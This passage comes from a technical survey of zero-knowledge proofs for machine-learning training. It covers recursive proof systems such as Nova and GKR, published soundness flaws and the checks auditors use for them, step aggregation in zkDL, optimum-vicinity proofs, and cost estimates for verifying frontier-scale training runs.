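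The proposed remedies make the circuit too weak to compute the hash, either by choosing a hash function that needs a deeper circuit or by committing to some intermediate values to divide the computation into shallower circuits. It is not yet known whether either remedy is secure. For the eight-layer network, committing to every layer's outputs and the gradients with respect to them would add about 131,000 values per step, only 6% of the number of weights.

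Khovratovich and colleagues do not apply the attack to any proof of training. The arithmetic of a training step gives a prover little opportunity to use it, because the verifier knows the specification and the operations (matrix products, rounding and ReLU) involve no hashing. Membership paths do involve hashing, so a designer should prove them separately or use a different hash function for them.

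The linking circuit is a greater concern because it must compute the Fiat–Shamir hash, so the remedies above can't be applied if the system proves that circuit with GKR. Kaizen and VeriDP both combine GKR-style proofs with recursion, so their auditors should check which proof system is used for the linking circuit. A system that commits to all the circuit's intermediate values, as Nova does, lacks the property that the attack exploits, although Khovratovich and colleagues warn that other attacks may exist.

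### Falafel's objection to arithmetic hash functions

Most recursive systems compute their challenges with an arithmetic hash function such as Poseidon. In *Falafel*, Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues (2026) object to using such functions for Fiat–Shamir, and to what they call "less-understood assumptions" in earlier proofs of training. Arithmetic hash functions are much newer than standard hash functions, so cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses. They are also easier to compute inside a circuit, and the attack on GKR requires the circuit to compute the hash.

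Replacing hash functions like Poseidon with standard ones like SHA makes recursion slower. Hashing the sumcheck messages for one step of the eight-layer network would take over 3 million constraints with SHA, compared with about 65,000 with Poseidon. The difference is small relative to a folded step of 100 million constraints, but it could make up most of the recursive circuit in a design like Kaizen's, which keeps the matrix arithmetic out of that circuit.

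Falafel proves federated learning, in which several parties train on their own data and a server combines their updates. It produces a 70 kB proof for one training round of LeNet in about 150 seconds. Bontekoe and colleagues report that the proof is 10 to 15 times smaller than in earlier work and takes a similar time to produce. Proving training therefore doesn't require an arithmetic hash function, though results for one round don't show how the method would perform over 10,000 linked steps.

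### The flaw in Nova's two-curve code

The original Nova paper describes the scheme on one elliptic curve, but Nova's developers implemented it on a cycle of two. For a time, only the code specified that version, and nobody had proved it secure. Nguyen, Boneh and Setty (2023), in *Revisiting the Nova Proof System on a Cycle of Curves*, found that it was insecure. In 116 milliseconds, they produced a valid-looking proof of $2^{75}$ rounds of MinRoot, the deliberately slow function, which is more rounds than any computer could have carried out.

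zkSecurity's *The zero-knowledge attack of the year might just have happened* (2023) explains the mistake. Each circuit outputs a hash of its state and running claim, but the next circuit on the same curve can check that hash only after it has passed through a circuit on the other curve. Every claim therefore contains two hashes, one for each curve. The final proof included an unnecessary extra claim, and the verifier checked a hash in that claim instead of the corresponding hash in the latest one.

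The repair removes the extra claim and checks both hashes in the latest claim. Nguyen and colleagues proved the new version secure, and it is also more efficient. Kothapalli and colleagues updated their library and now refer to the 2023 paper for its specification.

An auditor should first confirm that the trainer used a repaired version. For any two-curve system, they should then list every value the final verifier receives and trace it to a hash in the latest claim that the verifier checks. They can also take two honest runs, replace one claim or state in the first proof with its counterpart from the second, and confirm that the verifier rejects the result. Repeating this for every component tests each link separately.

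Nguyen and colleagues also found that Nova's folding is *malleable*, meaning that an attacker can use a proof of one statement to make a proof of a related statement without knowing its witness. Having a valid proof is therefore weak evidence of who trained a model. In a dispute over a stolen model, the auditor should also look for commitments that the trainer logged publicly before training began.

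Wrong parameters can do as much damage as a missing check. zkSecurity reported in April 2026 that three implementations of LaBRADOR, a lattice-based proof system, were broken because of parameter choices that looked reasonable. In the worst case, only one bit of soundness remained, so a cheating prover would succeed about half the time. The error budget therefore has to use the parameter values in the code.

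### The missing check in a regression proof

The proof of a single step can also be faulty, and recursion then repeats the fault throughout the run. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, develops a protocol for a bank that suspects a company of training on its stolen records. The protocol proves each gradient-descent step for linear or logistic regression and shows which training records belong to the bank. While analysing the protocol, Sharma found that the verifier for linear regression did not check that the errors were consistent with the labels. The thesis adds this check and shows that the remaining probability of error is negligible.

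For example, in the second step of the one-weight toy run, the weight is 2 and the example is $(1,4)$, so the error should be 2 − 4 = −2. If no check ties the error to the label, the prover can claim −64 instead. The gradient is then −64, and the update, computed correctly from that gradient, raises the weight from 2 to 10. The data, the prediction, the gradient formula and the update would all pass their checks.

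Tests with honest proofs can't reveal a missing check, because an honest proof passes with or without it. The auditor should list every equation in the training step, change one intermediate value at a time, and recompute everything that depends on it before running the prover. Otherwise, a later check would probably reject the proof, and the auditor wouldn't notice the missing one.

Sharma's protocol has another gap. It commits to the training data twice, by column to prove the training and by row to compare records with the bank's, but it doesn't prove that the two commitments contain the same data. A dishonest company could commit to the bank's records for training and to harmless records for the comparison. The same risk arises whenever a system uses a Merkle root for the dataset and a polynomial commitment for each batch, so an auditor should look for a proof that the two agree.

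## Deciding whether to prove every step of a given run

Even a sound proof of every training step can be the wrong choice for a run, because it may take too long to produce or prove more about the procedure than anyone needs to know. A trainer can avoid recursion by proving many steps together, proving something about the final model alone, or committing to every step and proving only those an auditor picks. The trainer has to choose before training starts, because most of these options need reproducible arithmetic and early commitments to the data, the seed and the initial model.

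### Questions to settle before training

| Question | Recursion suits the run if | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What is in dispute? | The procedure: which data, in what order, for how many steps | Prove a property of the final model |
| How many steps, and how large a model? | Proving time per step, times the number of steps, fits the budget | Prove a sample of steps |
| Who verifies, and how often? | Many parties check, or the proof goes on a public ledger | Give a few auditors separate or aggregated proofs |
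| Is the length known in advance? | No | If it is, one circuit for the run is also possible |
| Do intermediate models need proofs? | Yes, possibly after any step | Aggregate steps and prove the model at the end of each group |
| Is fixed-point training acceptable? | Yes | Check samples of the floating-point computation |

Suppose linking takes $R$ seconds per step and checking a separate step proof takes $v$ seconds. Over $N$ steps, linking adds $NR$ seconds to the prover's work and saves about $Nv$ seconds each time the run is verified, so it reduces total computation only if the run is verified more than $R/v$ times. With the earlier example figures of 30 seconds and 50 milliseconds, that is 600 times, however long the run. Nova's linking circuit takes only about 0.02 seconds per step, so if the training step itself suits Nova, linking reduces total computation even if the run is verified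 only once.

Whether fixed-point training is acceptable depends mainly on the precision it needs. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues trained MobileNet v2, a small image-recognition network, in fixed point with little or no loss of accuracy. Rounding to the nearest value instead of dropping the remainder improved accuracy by up to 11%. Each extra bit of precision roughly doubled the proving time because it doubled the size of the lookup tables. A step on a single image took 47.5 seconds to prove at a scale of $2^{12}$ and 328 seconds at $2^{15}$.

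### Aggregating steps without recursion

zkDL, the system of Sun and colleagues, avoids the layer-by-layer order of a GKR-style proof by committing to the values on both sides of every ReLU, and to the old and new parameters at every step. Each matrix product then has fixed inputs and outputs, so the prover can prove products from step 900 and step 3 together, with the same random challenges. For eight layers and 1,024 steps, stacking 8,192 products adds only 13 rounds to the sumcheck for one product. The shared commitments keep the steps in order.

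The December 2023 preprint reports tests on a network with 10 million parameters, batches of 64 and one A100 graphics processor. Multiplying its per-step averages by 10,000 gives these totals:

| Steps proved together | Proving | Commitments and proofs | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (layer by layer, in sequence) | 5.7 days | 8.4 GB | 5.3 days |
| 1 | 17 hours | 2.8 GB | 18 hours |
| 16 | 2.3 hours | 620 MB | 2.3 hours |
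| 1,024 | 2.4 hours | 87 MB | 32 minutes |

The preprint's headline figure of less than a second per update is therefore an average over groups of at least 16 steps. Proving a single step alone takes about 6 seconds, and proving layer by layer takes 45 to 49 seconds, which may explain why Peng and colleagues report tens of seconds for the same system.

Aggregating steps speeds up proving by giving the graphics processor large, uniform batches of work, although in theory it doesn't reduce the total proving work. The gains in speed stop at about 16 steps because the processor's memory is full. Larger groups still shrink the proof and the verifier's work, but the trainer has to keep more data. At four bytes per parameter, the checkpoints for 1,024 steps take 41 GB, and those for all 10,000 steps would take 400 GB, in addition to the activations and gradients.

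Unlike an IVC proof, the result grows with the length of the run, though only slowly if the trainer aggregates everything. It is also slow to check because the verifier's work is mostly sequential. The tests covered only fully connected networks with ReLU and a squared-error loss. Convolutions need their own groups, and a network with many different layer sizes has fewer layers that can be stacked together.

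### Proving that the final model is near the optimum

If a model's loss has a single lowest point, the trainer can prove that the final model is close to that point instead of proving the training steps. Tan and colleagues call this *optimum vicinity* and define a model $w$ as $\epsilon$-vicinal if its distance from the optimal model $w^*$ is at most $\epsilon$.

Nobody needs to know $w^*$ to check this. The gradient is zero at $w^*$. If the loss is *$m$-strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $m$ in every direction, the gradient grows by at least $m$ for each unit of distance from $w^*$. Therefore

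$$\lVert w-w^*\rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2}{m}$$

The exact $m$ is usually unknown, but adding the common regularization term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ to any convex loss guarantees that $m$ is at least $\lambda$, so the verifier can safely use $\lambda$ instead.

For the one-weight model with both examples, $(2,6)$ and $(1,4)$, and $\lambda = 1$, the gradient of the total loss is $6w - 16$, so the optimum is about 2.667. At 2.25, where the two-step run ended, the gradient is −2.5 and the proof would guarantee only that the weight is within 2.5 of the optimum, although the true distance is 0.42. At 2.66, the gradient is −0.04 and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.04. A trainer who stops early can therefore prove very little this way, even if every step was correct.

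Tan and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard classifiers with convex losses. They cite work that recasts two-layer ReLU networks and some other regularized networks as convex problems, but they don't prove training for any of these. They say their technique can't be applied to the networks Kaizen targets. In an ordinary deep network, a zero gradient doesn't identify the best model, because the gradient can be zero at many points.

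One advantage of the method over replaying the run is that there is no seed to manipulate. Tan and colleagues trained logistic regression with 1,000 different seeds and looked at predictions where the reference model's probability was below 0.45 or above 0.55. For 13.5% of these predictions on one dataset, at least one seed reversed the answer. None of 1,000 randomly sampled models within 0.01 of the optimum reversed any such prediction.

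To check how close the model is to the optimum, the circuit computes the gradient over the dataset once, however long training took. It uses interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower bound through every operation, so rounding can't make the model look closer to the optimum than it is. Compared with proving 1,000 passes over the data, this took about 246 times fewer gates in a Boolean circuit, but only 3.7 to 4.6 times fewer multiplications in an arithmetic circuit, the kind most recursive systems use. The method therefore gives a smaller circuit only if training takes more than about 4 passes with Boolean circuits, or more than 220 to 270 with arithmetic circuits. For a dataset of 246,013 records with 121 features, the proof took 4.9 hours, and one party sent the other 106 GB of data.

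An optimum-vicinity proof doesn't show how the prover found the weight. Any weight close enough to 2.667 passes, whether the prover reached it in two steps, in a million, with another optimizer, or by guessing. The proof also can't show how much compute the trainer used, or that the trainer added noise to protect individual records. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) addresses the noise problem for convex losses by providing privacy guarantees that anyone can check with less compute than training took.

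For large language models, Liang and colleagues prove a different property of the final model. The auditor chooses an objective, such as the loss on a piece of text or the difference in loss between two groups. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test text, so the trainer can't tune the model to it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds. The result measures what the model can do, and would be equally valid if the trainer had stolen the model.

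### Pre-training at frontier scale

Zero-knowledge proofs would add roughly 500,000-fold overhead to training, according to an estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At that ratio, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

Newer systems do better, but on an easier task called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters while the original weights stay fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one LoRA step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on one graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Even at that ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion. Pre-training is also harder to prove than LoRA, because it changes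 every weight at every step, while the LoRA prover commits to the fixed weights only once, which takes up to 554 seconds.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that finite-field proofs check a different computation from the hardware's, because the hardware rounds. Large models normally train in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with eight significant bits. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, whereas 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. Graphics processors usually add up the products in a matrix multiplication in a more precise format, but with larger numbers the order of addition can still change the result. Sumcheck depends on rearranging sums, which is valid in a finite field. Applied directly to floating-point results, it would reject matrix products that the hardware computed correctly.

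Training with 8-bit integers and 32-bit sums would avoid this problem, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say no frontier model is fully pre-trained that way.

Their June 2026 proposal, which Xia and colleagues cite under the more cautious title *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, is to prove only the parts of a run that an auditor challenges:

1. The trainer commits to the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights.
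2. During training, the trainer hashes six tensors per layer at every step and publishes the roots in a chain. A separate device hashes the traffic between machines, so the trainer can't invent a run that never took place.
3. Once the chain is fixed, the auditor picks a step, a tensor and random entries in it.
4. The trainer repeats that step and proves the chosen entries, using circuits that reproduce BF16 rounding exactly.

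Checking 4,605 random entries per tensor leaves at most a $10^{-20}$ chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the entries. The chance is 63% for an error that affects 0.01% of them.

The projected overhead of 2–10% covers the trainer's deterministic arithmetic, hashing and storage, but not proving, so it can't be compared directly with the estimate of $5\times10^5$ for proving the training. Xia and colleagues mention a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate values in a similar way and later re-executes samples in trusted hardware. Its measured training overhead was 11–36%, so 2–10% may be optimistic.

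Proving is an additional cost. A challenge that covers a full step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000, even though it checks only sampled entries. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10 of these challenges and 10,600 smaller ones, at a total cost of $326,000. Running a full-step challenge on every step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed training budget.

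Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. To hide training on twice the declared data, a trainer would have to use undeclared records in about half the steps, and seven randomly checked steps would expose this with 99% probability. But the suggested 10,610 challenges cover at most 10.6% of the steps, so a trainer who falsified a single step would go undetected at least 89% of the time. One false step can be enough to change the result, since in the toy run a prover who could choose the momentum freely reached any weight they liked in a single update.

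Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation in native floating point for a model with even a million parameters, and that a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force them to redesign the protocol. Their target of a working prototype within about 36 months depends on solving this problem. Their design covers only dense models and would need extensions for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and for reinforcement learning.

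Recursion would still be useful in such a scheme. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use it to combine the proofs for different layers and steps into a single proof of about 200 kB. It could also link all 100,000 steps without proving their arithmetic. A small circuit could check that each entry in the hash chain follows the last, add the step's declared compute to a running total, and compare the total with a legal limit. This would take about 42 minutes for the whole run, at 25,000 constraints per step (including Nova's linking circuit) and 1 microsecond per constraint. The auditor would then know that the declared total is correct for the declared steps, and could use the compute-intensive challenges to test whether the declarations are true.

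### Three runs

In the first case, a company fine-tunes MobileNet v2, a small convolutional network, for 1,000 steps on one image each, and a regulator will check the run once. The length is known, nobody needs proofs of intermediate models, and fixed-point training works. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues prove each batch separately, and each proof takes about 10 milliseconds to check, so the regulator would need 10 seconds for the whole run. At their measured rates, proving would take between 13 hours and 3.8 days, depending on the precision. Linking the proofs would add 30 seconds per step, or more than 8 hours in total, to save the regulator those 10 seconds, so separate proofs are the better choice. The company does have to reveal the architecture. If the company trains only the last layer, with a regularized logistic loss, the problem becomes convex and an optimum-vicinity proof may be enough.

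For a 10-million-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps, the choice between aggregation and recursion depends mostly on who will check the proof. If one auditor with a GPU will check a fully connected ReLU network, zkDL's aggregated proof takes about 2.4 hours to generate and half an hour to check. Recursion is worth the extra computation if thousands of customers have to check the model, or if the trainer wants a proof that covers training up to any chosen step. On one machine, recursion would take about 8 days at SUMMER's rate for its recurrent network, or about 104 days at the 15 minutes per step that Liang and colleagues report for Kaizen on VGG-11. Sharing the work among many machines would reduce the time.

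A trainer could combine the two by aggregating 1,024 steps at a time and linking the ten resulting proofs recursively, but would first have to replace zkDL's commitment scheme with one that is faster to verify. Checking one of these groups takes 195 seconds on a graphics processor, which is far too much work to put inside a circuit.

A pre-training run with billions of parameters is too large to prove in full, whatever the answers to the other questions. Its trainer should commit to the run as it happens, prove only the steps that are challenged, and use a test like Liang and colleagues' for claims about what the final model can do. This approach supports claims about total compute or data, but not a claim that every update was computed honestly. Fine-tuning the same model can be small enough to prove in full. Xia and colleagues measured 253 seconds to prove a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens for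 a 7-billion-parameter model, so proving 1,000 such steps would take about three days on one graphics processor. A trainer could prove all of them and, if many people need to check the result, combine the proofs into one.
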